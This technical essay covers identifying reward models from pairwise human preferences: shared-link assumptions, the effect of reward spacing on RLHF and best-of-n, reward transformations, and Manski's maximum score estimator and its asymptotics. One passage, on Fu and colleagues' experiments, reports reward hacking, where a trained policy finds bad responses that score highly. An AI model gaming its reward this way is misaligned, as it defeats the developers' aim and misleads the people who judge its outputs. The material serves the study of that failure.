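Two-response data can still identify the spacing if one assumes something about the shape of the reward. The main result of this kind is in Matzkin's (1992) *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and the Binary Choice Models*. In a threshold-crossing model, a person says yes when a function of observed variables exceeds a random term. Matzkin shows that both the function and the distribution of the random term can be identified without assuming a parametric form for either. An earlier version, *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Choice and the Threshold-Crossing Models*, uses the same conditions to obtain strongly consistent estimators of both, which converge to the truth with probability one.

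A model can drop the parametric form and still keep other restrictions. The paper's catalogue record lists concavity, monotonicity and homogeneity of degree one among its keywords. Homogeneity of degree one means that multiplying all the inputs by a number multiplies the output by the same number. This property can replace the chains of responses in Kallus's proof. Suppose two homogeneous indices h and k fit the same choices, so that k = m(h). Doubling the inputs doubles both h and k, so m(2h) = 2m(h), and the same holds for any other positive factor. Again m must be proportional to its argument, at least for positive gaps, and swapping the two responses extends this to negative ones.

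Matzkin (2001) remarks in *Nonparametric Estimation of Nonadditive Random Functions* that economic theory may imply such properties. For instance, a firm's minimum cost doubles when the prices of all its inputs double. No comparable theory exists for responses to prompts. An answer with twice as many facts and examples is rarely twice as good, and may be worse. Monotonicity in something like factual accuracy is easier to defend, but it does not fix the spacing alone, since any increasing transformation of a monotone function is still monotone.

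A linear reward is a special case of a homogeneous one, and there the shared link has a striking effect. In the earlier example with correct facts (weight 3) and worked examples (weight 2), the majorities on pairs with feature differences of (1, −1) and (−1, 2) only put the ratio of the example weight to the fact weight between 0.5 and 1. But both kinds of pair have a reward gap of exactly 1, so under a shared link a wins equally often in each. Equal probabilities mean equal gaps:

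(fact weight) − (example weight) = 2 × (example weight) − (fact weight).

The ratio is therefore exactly 2/3, and the cone of admissible weights shrinks to a single direction.

Close calls are also no longer special, as they are under the median restriction. With a shared link and a linear reward, all feature differences with an 80% choice probability lie on a plane parallel to the one where annotators split evenly, so a set of clear wins can identify the direction as well as close calls can.

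### Index sufficiency and independent noise

The assumption that the link is shared has two common forms, which differ in strength. Index sufficiency means that the choice probability depends on the pair only through the reward gap. Independence means that the noise has the same distribution for every prompt and pair. Matzkin's *Nonparametric Identification* presents independence as an optional restriction on an index model.

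Index sufficiency alone allows the noise to change with the gap. Suppose the noise is normal and its standard deviation equals the square of the gap. A gap of 1 then gives the better response a choice probability of 0.84, a gap of 2 gives it 0.69 and a gap of 4 gives it 0.60. The probability depends only on the gap but falls as the gap grows, so an analyst who assumed an increasing link would rank the gaps in reverse order.

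When features are discrete, index sufficiency alone barely constrains the weights. Nearly any weight vector gives each kind of feature difference its own index value, and a sufficiently jagged link can then assign the right probability to each value. In the example with facts and examples, even a weight of 1 on facts and 0.1 on examples would fit, because a jagged link could give the resulting indices, 0.9 and −0.8, the same probability.

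Independence rules such links out because the link is then the distribution function of the noise, which never decreases and increases strictly wherever the noise has positive density. A link can also increase when the noise depends on the gap. For example, if the noise is normal with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the gap, larger gaps come with more noise, but the choice probability still rises with the gap. Noise with a suitable fixed distribution would produce the same choice probabilities. An increasing shared link is therefore enough for identification, and independence is one reason the link might be increasing.

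### Comparing gaps between prompts

When prompts share a link, choices on one prompt can help measure the reward gaps on another. In the earlier example of three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2.5, the choices revealed only that the lower gap is smaller than the upper one. Suppose a second prompt has four responses with rewards 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Each response beats the one just below it equally often, so the steps between them have the same size, h. On this prompt, the better response wins with probability 0.73 when the gap is 2h and 0.82 when it is 3h. These are the two probabilities between neighbouring responses on the first prompt, so the gaps there are also 2h and 3h. The middle reward is therefore 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest, whereas the first prompt's choices alone allowed it to be anywhere in the lower half.

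Once the analyst has identified the link from other prompts, they can also use a pair's choice probability to calculate the reward gap for a prompt with only two responses. A developer can therefore collect three or more responses for a varied subset of prompts and use the link identified from them to calculate the gaps for the rest.

When all prompts share a link, they also share a unit of reward. If every prompt had its own link, each would have its own unit, and a developer could not say whether the gap between the best and worst answers to a coding question is larger than the gap between the best and worst poems. The constant for each prompt remains unidentified, as it does when the link is known.

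### A confusing pair and a clear pair

These comparisons between gaps depend on the assumption that all pairs are equally noisy. Suppose one pair consists of two long legal analyses with a true reward gap of 2. One contains a serious error deep in the text that most annotators miss, so the better analysis wins only 60% of the time. Another pair consists of two short factual answers with a true gap of 1. The difference is easy to see, so the better answer wins 90% of the time.

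The majority is right about both pairs, so a method that relies only on the median restriction ranks both correctly. Under the common-link restriction, the 90% pair must have the larger gap, although its true gap is half as large as the other pair's. Logistic training would assign gaps of about 0.41 to the legal analyses and 2.20 to the short answers, a ratio of 0.18 instead of 2, which is off by a factor of about 11. Another link would change the size of the error but not remove it, because every increasing function assigns the larger gap to the larger probability. If the noise is normal, the true gaps and choice probabilities imply a standard deviation of 7.9 for the legal analyses and 0.78 for the short answers.

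Differences in noise can also distort the inferred direction of a linear reward. In the example with facts and examples, both kinds of pair have a gap of 1. Suppose that annotators find the first kind confusing and choose correctly 60% of the time, but choose correctly 90% of the time on the second kind. An analyst who assumes a shared link infers that the second gap is larger, which requires the ratio of the example weight to the fact weight to exceed 2/3. This rules out the true ratio, which is exactly 2/3. The wider cone derived from the majorities still contains the true direction.

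Whether the data can reveal such an error depends on how the pairs are connected. Suppose responses a, b and c to the same prompt have rewards 0, 1 and 2. Response b is a copy of a with an obvious mistake corrected, and beats a 90% of the time. Response c takes a different approach, is hard to compare with a, and beats a only 60% of the time. If c also wins a majority against b, a shared link requires c to beat a at least 90% of the time, which the 60% figure violates. Davidson and Marschak call this requirement strong stochastic transitivity and show that, for three options, it is necessary and sufficient for a utility function in their sense to exist.

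If the confusing and the clear pair belong to different prompts, the error may leave no trace. Let each prompt have its own noise level, σ(x), so that

P(a beats b) = F((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/σ(x)).

A reward r(x,y) with noise scale σ(x) implies the same choice probabilities as the reward r(x,y)/σ(x) with the same F and equal noise everywhere. Unless the analyst restricts the form of the reward, no number of comparisons can distinguish a hard prompt with large reward gaps from an easy prompt with small ones. The relative spacing of rewards within a prompt is safer, because differences in noise between prompts do not affect it. A cautious analyst could therefore assume a shared link only within groups of similar prompts, such as short factual questions, and accept a separate unit of reward for each group.

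## Which uses of a reward need more than a ranking

A reward identified only as a ranking, or only up to a separate unit for each prompt, may still be good enough for its purpose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. A kind of data is sufficient for a use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. One can therefore sort the uses by the changes to the reward that they tolerate:

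| Use of the reward | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to a prompt | Any increasing transformation, which may differ between prompts |
| Training on rewards standardised within each prompt | A constant and a positive factor for each prompt |
| Training with a budget for average divergence from a reference model | A constant for each prompt, and one positive factor for all prompts |
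| Comparing two models' average reward on the same prompts | A constant for each prompt, and one positive factor for all prompts |
| Training with a fixed penalty on divergence | A constant for each prompt |

### Picking the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give a formula for the result. Let π(y) be the model's probability of writing response y, and C(y) the probability that y scores above a fresh response from the same model. If any single response is very unlikely, best-of-n returns y with probability close to

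n · π(y) · C(y)^(n−1).

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It returns y when y is drawn and no other draw scores higher, so the reward affects the probability of returning y only through the ranking. With three equally likely responses and n = 2, the probabilities of being returned are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9 from worst to best, whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4.

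Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because an increasing transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". This is true of best-of-n and of a policy that always gives the top-ranked response, but not of the usual way of training language models.

### Training with a limit on divergence

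Developers usually don't want a model to put all its probability on the top-scoring response, partly because the reward model makes mistakes. They therefore penalise the policy π for moving away from a reference model π_ref. For one prompt, they maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π_ref. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

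π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence of π from π*, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*. The best policy is therefore proportional to the reference times exp(r/β).

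Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β), so the policy stays the same. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so it changes the policy if β is fixed. If the developer instead fixes a divergence budget and adjusts β to use it up, β doubles along with the rewards and the policy stays the same. This assumes the budget is too small for the policy to put all its probability on the top responses. Even with a fixed budget, the policy depends on the relative sizes of the reward gaps.

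Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference model:

| Rewards | β | Policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 2.3 | 0.12, 0.19, 0.69 | 0.27 |

At β = 1, the two lists of rewards lead to very different policies, but the second policy's divergence is three times as large. Raising β to 2.3 for the second policy lowers its divergence to 0.27, the same as the first's, and removes most of the difference between the policies. The remaining difference comes from the spacing of the rewards.

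Some errors in spacing reduce the achieved reward more than others. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model's average reward is 1. Within the budget of 0.27, the best policy raises the average by 0.58. A developer who believes the rewards are 0, 1 and 4 raises it by 0.56. One who believes they are 0, 1 and 1.01 also has the ranking right, but raises it by 0.45 because the resulting policy splits most of the probability between the top two responses.

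### Dividing a budget among prompts

In Kallus's formulation, the budget applies to the average divergence over all prompts, so every prompt has the same β. The policy then moves furthest on prompts with large reward gaps, where moving increases reward the most. This requires the gaps on different prompts to be on a common scale.

In the earlier example of noisy comparisons, the true gap was 2 between two legal analyses and 1 between two short answers, but logistic training produced estimates of 0.41 and 2.20. Suppose both responses to each prompt are equally likely under the reference model. With the true gaps and β = 1, the policy gives the better analysis with probability 0.88 and the better short answer with probability 0.73. Its total gain in true reward over the reference is 0.99. With the estimated gaps and the same average divergence from the reference, the probabilities are 0.61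 and 0.92, and the gain falls to 0.64. The policy loses about a third of the possible gain even though the reward model ranks both pairs correctly.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, avoids this error by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and dividing their rewards by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) interprets this as giving each prompt its own penalty weight, β times the standard deviation of its rewards. With two responses per prompt, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels out. In the example, the better response to each prompt would then have a probability of 0.82 at the same average divergence, for a gain of 0.96. The drawback is that GRPO allows as much divergence on a prompt whose responses hardly differ in quality as on one where the choice matters a great deal.

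### Averages and sums

The spacing between rewards also matters whenever outcomes are random. Suppose one model always gives the middle response of three, while a second gives the best or the worst with equal probability. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the models have the same average reward. If they are 0, 1 and 4, the second model's average is twice as high, and if they are 0, 1 and 1.5, the first model's is higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have random consequences, a ranking of outcomes is not enough in general to find the best policy. Preferences between lotteries would be enough, because they identify the total reward of each course of events up to the choice of unit and zero point. Annotators could supply them by choosing, for example, between getting the middle response for sure and a coin flip between the best and the worst.

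Adding rewards for different qualities also takes more than a ranking on each quality. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares two responses on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first beats a reference response 90% of the time on both qualities. The second beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Under a logistic link, the reward gaps add up to 4.39 for both responses, so they tie. Under a normal link, the sums are 2.56 and 2.20, so the first response ranks higher. Without knowing the link, a developer can't tell which response has the higher total, even with perfect data on each quality.

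The rewards may also come in unrelated units. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines 0-or-1 scores from a checklist with the unbounded output of a reward model. Before training, it puts them on a common scale, which it estimates from the initial policy's responses and then keeps fixed. *GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward separately within a group of responses before adding them. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies this method to an image generator, because in a plain weighted sum the reward with the largest variance dominates. Training on both rewards raised a measure of faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5% and a measure of human preference by 3.5%, whereas training on either one alone made the other worse. Standardising prevents this dominance, but rewards with equal variance may not be equally important, and the spacing within each reward stays the same.

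### Ranking accuracy and the trained model

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. If best-of-n needs only a ranking and training needs more, accuracy should predict the results of best-of-n better than those of training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a benchmark score predicted how well a reward model selects responses better than how well it trains a language model. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. When 113 reward models were used to choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other tests, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the resulting performance. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Low scores roughly identified the weakest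 reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained or had been trained on different prompts, so the spacing between rewards explains at most part of the difference between the two uses.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, isolated the effect of spacing more directly. They treated an existing reward model as the true reward and made a copy that ranked all responses identically but scored them closer together. They also trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data, and put all the rewards on the same overall scale. They then used each one to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The perfectly accurate copy raised the true reward much more slowly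 than the ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of Pythia's own responses correctly.

The policy learns from differences in reward among the responses it produces. When the variance of these rewards is small, so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. In the experiment, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative correlation may not be typical. Accuracy matters more as training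 goes on, since the true reward can start to fall once the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

*RewardBench 2*'s weak result for PPO may be partly due to the choice of benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation with downstream performance of 0.34 for best-of-n and 0.48 for PPO. Accuracy on suitable comparisons can therefore help predict the results of training too, though with a correlation of 0.48, other factors could still matter a lot.

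### Transforming the reward before training

Since training depends on the spacing of rewards, developers can change its outcome by transforming the reward without altering the ranking. Suppose two responses beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Most people would barely notice the difference between them, but with logistic rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response relative to the other by 10. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues propose training on the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference response, which reduces the factor to 1.01.

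*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a response beats a reference response as the reward. This helps when the link is unknown, because observationally equivalent combinations of reward and link agree on this probability. A reward model that fits the choices well therefore gives the same training signal under any of them. However, training now aims for a high chance of beating the reference response rather than a high value of the original reward.

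Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO and measuring how often another language model preferred its answers to those from before training, with a correction for length:

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Untransformed | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-probability of beating a reference | 47.6% |
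| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Probability of beating a reference | 70.8% |

The collapse in the first two rows is reward hacking, in which the policy finds bad responses that score well. Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 worked almost as well as the best method, even though at any given moment it is a linear transformation and preserves their relative spacing. Standardising is also linear, but it failed. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from shrinking the rewards relative to the fixed penalty on divergence, as in the example with three responses. A separate test supports this explanation, since a heavier penalty also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues add that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run and mainly makes it less important to stop at the right moment.

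A more radical option is to train on ranks. Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's reward with the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score lower, estimated from 100 samples per prompt. With three equally likely responses, and counting ties as half, the new rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, however far apart the original rewards were. They can then transform these rewards again to suit how the policy will be used. For best-of-4 sampling, a transformation that gives more weight to the top ranks raised win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best competing method.

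*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses ranks for a computational reason as well. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so Z always equals β(exp(1/β) − 1). Estimating Z by sampling could take about 10^40 responses if the rewards were normally distributed and β were 0.1. With Z known, a model can learn from single scored responses instead of pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, this raised the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO, which learns from pairs, reached 30.2%.

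Training on ranks doesn't require knowing how much better one response is than another, because its objective ignores those differences. If the worst of three responses is slightly clumsy on one prompt and dangerous on another, both get a reward of 1/6, and the policy is trained equally strongly to avoid them.

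## The maximum score estimator

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, but they can also be trained to maximise it. For a linear reward, this gives the maximum score estimator, which Manski proposed in 1975 and analysed further in 1985. It chooses the direction of the weight vector that correctly predicts the most annotator choices.

### Accuracy as a training objective

Let y = 1 if the annotator picks response a and y = −1 if they pick response b. Candidate weights w predict a when w·X > 0 and b when w·X < 0. The score of w is the share of comparisons in which y and w·X have the same sign. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the score, so the estimator can find only the direction of w.

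Take the earlier reward with weight 3 on correct facts and weight 2 on worked examples, and compare it with a rival that has weights 2 and 3:

| Feature difference (facts, examples) | Annotator's choice | Index with weights (3, 2) | Index with weights (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | a | 1, right | −1, wrong |
| (−1, 2) | a | 1, right | 4, right |
| (4, −3) | a | 6, right | −1, wrong |
| (3, −4) | b | 1, wrong | −6, right |
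| (−2, 1) | b | −4, right | −1, right |
| (1, 1) | b | 5, wrong | 5, wrong |

The true weights score four out of six, and the rival weights score three. But a fact weight of 10 and an example weight of 9 score five, as does every direction with a positive fact weight and a ratio of example weight to fact weight between 0.75 and 1. The true ratio of 0.67 is outside this range because one annotator picked the worse response in the (3, −4) comparison. Rosen and Ura point out that Manski defined the estimate as the whole set of best-scoring directions.

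In a large enough sample, such mistakes average out. Under the median restriction, the true direction predicts the majority choice in every pair, and no other prediction from the features can be right more often. Another direction loses accuracy only on pairs where it predicts the minority choice, and on each of these its chance of being right is lower by |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that a is chosen over b.

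A few careless choices between very unequal responses can greatly shift the direction that logistic training finds, because the logistic loss on a wrong choice grows with the reward gap between the responses. The maximum score objective counts each of those choices as one error, however large the gap.

The estimator converges to the true direction under few conditions beyond those that identify it. Chen, Lee and Sung (2013) list the standard conditions in *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*. Besides the median restriction and Manski's rank and support conditions, the paper requires that no choice is certain and that the weights lie in a bounded region once one of them is fixed at 1 or −1. It also notes that the median restriction holds if swapping the noise terms e_a and e_b leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The two terms may therefore be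 correlated, for example because the annotator's mood affects both judgements.

If all features are discrete, the estimator can at best find the cone of admissible directions, and it may not narrow the cone as far as the choice probabilities allow. Khan and colleagues trace this to exact ties. When annotators split evenly on a pair, predicting either winner gives the same expected score, so maximising the score does not use the equation that the tie implies.

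### Why the error shrinks at the cube-root rate

Let d be the angle, in radians, between a rival direction and the true one. The two directions predict different winners only when the feature difference lies in the wedges between their dividing planes, and the share of comparisons where this happens is proportional to d. Feature differences in the wedges are close to the true plane, so their index is at most of order d, and P differs from one half by a similar amount. The rival direction is therefore less accurate by order d on a share of comparisons proportional to d, which makes its total loss of accuracy of order d².

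The sampling noise comes from the same comparisons. About n·d of them fall in the wedges, and each one moves the true direction's lead over the rival up or down by one. The lead therefore fluctuates by about √(nd), and the difference in accuracy by √(nd)/n = √(d/n). A rival can beat the true direction by luck as long as this noise is at least as large as the loss. The two are equal when

d² = √(d/n), so d^(3/2) = n^(−1/2) and d = n^(−1/3).

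For example, suppose there are two independent, normally distributed features, and the noise is normal with the same standard deviation as the reward difference. The true direction then predicts 75% of choices correctly, while a direction 10 degrees away predicts 74.5%. In 1,000 comparisons, their predictions differ about 56 times. The true direction gets 5 more choices right on average, but the standard deviation of this difference is about 7, so the other direction often gets more right. With 8,000 comparisons, the average difference is 38 and the standard deviation is 21.

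Logistic regression has a faster rate because its likelihood is smooth. Rotating the weight vector by a small angle d changes the log-likelihood of every comparison by order d, so the noise in the average is of order d/√n. Setting this equal to the drop in expected log-likelihood, which is of order d², gives d of order n^(−1/2).

The relative difference in precision becomes large in big datasets. *Maximum Score and Non-Smooth M-Estimators with Multiway Dependence* (Chiang and Rafi, 2026) gives constants for this example which imply that the maximum score estimate has a standard deviation of 6.8 degrees at 1,000 independent comparisons and 0.68 degrees at a million. The corresponding figures for maximum likelihood with the correct normal link are 2.6 and 0.08 degrees.

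Kim and Pollard (1990) derived the large-sample distribution of the estimation error in *Cube Root Asymptotics*. As a rival direction turns away from the true one, more comparisons fall in the wedges where the two disagree, and the rival's score fluctuates like a random walk around an expected score that falls along a parabola. If we multiply the angles by n^(1/3) and rescale the score to match, the score curve approaches a Gaussian process minus a parabola as n grows. The estimation error, also multiplied by n^(1/3), approaches the distribution of the location of that limiting curve's highest point.

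With two features, the error is proportional to the value of t that maximises B(t) − t², where B is Brownian motion running in both directions from zero. This value has Chernoff's distribution, which is symmetric and has slightly lighter tails than a normal distribution. With more features, the random process depends on how feature differences are distributed along the whole dividing plane. To calculate a margin of error from this result, an analyst would have to estimate an unknown function, whereas a normal limit requires only a variance.

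### Smoothing the score

Up to a constant, counting correct predictions is the same as adding up y over all comparisons in which w predicts a win for a. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one. His estimator fixes one weight at 1 or −1 and maximises

Σ y · K(w·X/h),

where K is a smooth function that goes from 0 to 1 and h is a bandwidth that the analyst chooses. As h shrinks, K(w·X/h) approaches a step and the sum approaches the original score.

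The bandwidth trades noise against bias. The comparisons that matter most for the estimate have an index within about h of zero. There are about nh of these, so the random error is of order 1/√(nh). Smoothing also shifts the peak by an amount of order h^s. Here s is a whole number, at least 2, that is larger when the noise distribution and the density of the index are smoother near the dividing plane. K also has to be of a matching type. Setting h^s equal to 1/√(nh) gives h = n^(−1/(2s+1)) and an error of order

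n^(−s/(2s+1)).

With s = 2, the error shrinks at the rate n^(−2/5), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many comparisons instead of 1,000. With s = 4, it takes about 178 times as many. The limiting distribution is also normal, although at the fastest rate it is not centred on the true weights. Choosing a slightly smaller bandwidth removes this bias but slows convergence slightly.

Horowitz (1993), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence of Parameter Estimators in the Binary Response Model*, proved that n^(−s/(2s+1)) is the best achievable minimax rate of convergence under these assumptions. The minimax criterion judges an estimator by its worst performance over all the cases that the assumptions allow, which rules out estimators that do well for one direction and badly for its neighbours.

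The rate stays below root-n however large s is. Chiang and Rafi attribute this to a result by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain, who showed in 1986 that no regular estimator converges at the root-n rate under the median restriction alone. ("Regular" excludes estimators whose behaviour changes abruptly with small changes in the true weights.) Under that restriction, the Fisher information about the direction is zero.

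Estimating the reward direction at the root-n rate requires an assumption beyond the median restriction, such as a shared link. The median restriction fixes only whether each choice probability is above or below one half. If the true direction turns by a small angle, a change in the noise distribution can therefore keep almost all the choice probabilities as they were. They have to change only in a thin layer around the dividing plane, where the predicted majority switches. This layer can be arbitrarily thin, so the average comparison may carry arbitrarily little information about the turn.

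Smoothing also has practical drawbacks. In *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018) object that it needs stronger assumptions, and that the usual corrections for its bias work poorly when the noise level varies between comparisons. The second objection is serious because the main reason to rely on the median restriction is to allow for such variation.

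### Margins of error

The bootstrap is the usual way to get a margin of error without a formula. The analyst draws n comparisons with replacement from the n in the data, re-estimates the direction, repeats this many times and measures the spread of the estimates. This gives the wrong margin of error for the maximum score estimator, even with unlimited data.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2017), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators*, explain why the bootstrap fails using the two parts of the cube-root argument, the noise and the expected loss. Resampling reproduces the noise correctly but gets the expected loss wrong. In the population, expected accuracy falls along a smooth parabola on either side of the true direction. The bootstrap replaces the population with the sample, whose accuracy is a step function. Its unevenness still matters as n grows, because it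 stays about as large as the loss at distances comparable to the estimator's error.

Their repair is to put the parabola back. For each resample, the analyst maximises

S*(w) − S(w) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ V (w − ŵ),

where S* is the score in the resample, S is the score in the original data and ŵ is the original estimate. One weight is again fixed, so w contains only the others. Subtracting S removes the jagged part, and the last term adds a parabola with curvature V. The analyst can estimate V from how much the original score drops when the weights move a short distance from ŵ in each direction.

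In subsampling, an older remedy, the analyst re-estimates the direction on many random subsets of m comparisons, with m much smaller than n, and multiplies the spread of the estimates by (m/n)^(1/3). Estimates from small subsets vary over a wider range of directions, and over that range the full sample's score looks nearly smooth. Patra and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on m and that choosing m well is hard. They instead fit smooth estimates of the feature distribution and the choice probabilities, and draw artificial comparisons from those. Their method did best in their simulations, but the smooth estimates are hard to make with more than a few features.

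These methods also need the limit distribution to be continuous, which *Continuity of the Distribution Function of the argmax of a Gaussian Process* (2025) proves for maximum score. For the smoothed estimator, the ordinary bootstrap works. Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, found that tests based on the normal limit can have error rates far from the intended ones at realistic sample sizes. In his simulations, bootstrap critical values removed almost all this discrepancy.

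Rosen and Ura avoid large-sample approximations and test each candidate direction separately. Suppose a candidate predicts that a wins in each of 100 comparisons, which the analyst has selected by their features alone. If the candidate is correct, a should win each with probability at least one half. If a wins only 35 of them, the candidate is implausible, because 100 fair coin flips give 35 heads or fewer about 0.2% of the time. The actual test checks many such groups at once and uses simulated coin flips to set a threshold that allows for this. The candidates that pass form a confidence set.

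The confidence set is valid for any number of comparisons, even if the direction is not identified, so it is the safest choice for discrete text features. But testing enough candidates to map the set soon becomes impractical as features are added, so the method suits a reward with a few interpretable features better than one with 4,096.

### Finding the best direction

The score is piecewise constant and jumps when the predicted winner of a comparison changes, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Gradient descent, the standard way to train reward models, therefore cannot be used to maximize it.

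With two features, an exact search is easy. The directions consistent with each comparison form a semicircle. Chiang and Rafi sort the endpoints of the semicircles and go round the circle once, adding one to the score when a semicircle begins and subtracting one when it ends. They break ties between the best-scoring arcs at random, because a fixed rule would bias the estimate, and take the midpoint of the chosen arc.

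With many features the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If some direction agrees with every choice, a linear program finds one quickly. When noise rules out such a direction, the algorithm has to select which choices to get wrong, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of comparisons.

Integer programming handles this decision explicitly. It gives each comparison a variable z that is either 0 or 1, and maximises the sum of the z's subject to

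y · (w·X) > −M(1 − z),

where M is a large constant and the weights are bounded. If z is 1, then w has to predict the annotator's choice. If z is 0, the constraint has no effect. Allowing fractional values of z turns this into a linear program whose solution is an upper bound on the best score. Solvers then fix some of the z's at 0 or 1 and repeat, discarding combinations whose bound is below the best score found so far. They can prove that a solution is optimal, but the time this takes can grow steeply with the number of comparisons and features. An exact optimum isn't strictly necessary, since Cattaneo and colleagues only require a score whose shortfall from the maximum is small relative to n^(−2/3). At 1,000 comparisons n^(−2/3) is 0.01, so the shortfall should be well below ten comparisons.

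For larger problems, one can maximise the smoothed score by annealing, which means using gradient methods with a large h at first and reducing it in stages. With K equal to the logistic function σ, the objective resembles the logistic log-likelihood but sums σ instead of log σ. The loss from any one comparison is therefore bounded, and comparisons far from the dividing plane have almost no effect on the gradient. However, the objective can have many local maxima, and annealing may end in a poor one. The length of w also has to stay fixed, because otherwise training can undo the choice of h by lengthening w.

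Replacing the step function with a concave function such as log σ removes the local maxima. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting estimator can even converge at the root-n rate if the feature differences satisfy restrictive conditions.

For very large datasets, *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* proposes splitting the data into groups, estimating the direction in each and averaging the results. If n comparisons are split into m equal groups, each estimate has an error of order (n/m)^(−1/3), and averaging divides the random part by √m. The random error of the average is then of order n^(−1/3) · m^(−1/6), so using 64 groups halves it compared with a single estimate from all the data. The average also has a normal limit. However, m can't grow too fast with n, because averaging does not remove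 a bias that all the groups share.

### When annotators and prompts recur

The results so far assume independent comparisons. In preference datasets, the same annotators judge many prompts, and several annotators may judge the same prompt. Chiang and Rafi allow comparisons to be dependent if they share a cluster, such as an annotator or a prompt. They find that the maximum score estimate can then have a normal limit, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of annotators or the number of prompts, whichever is smaller.

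Suppose one annotator cares more about worked examples than the others do. All of that annotator's choices then pull the estimated direction the same way, and only adding more annotators averages this out. The noise shared across an annotator's choices is also smoother. Averaged over all the comparisons that one annotator might see, expected accuracy changes by an amount of order d when the direction turns by d, so with N annotators this part of the noise is of order d/√N. Setting it equal to the loss of d² gives d = N^(−1/2), the same rate as for logistic regression.

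Clustered data are still no better than independent data. With 100 annotators who each judge the same 100 prompts, the error from the 10,000 comparisons is of order 100^(−1/2) = 0.1, compared with 10,000^(−1/3) ≈ 0.046 if all the comparisons were independent. Maximum score converges at the same rate as logistic and probit regression on clustered data because clustering slows those methods even more.

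Noise specific to each comparison still adds a cube-root term. With N annotators and N prompts, this term shrinks relative to the clustered part by a factor of N^(−1/6), which is still 0.46 at N = 100. Chiang and Rafi simulate four designs with clustered noise. At 100 clusters of each kind, their formulas give a standard deviation of 4.2 degrees in a design with moderate clustering and 6.7 degrees in one with strong clustering. In the strong case, the 10,000 comparisons are about as informative as 1,100 independent ones.

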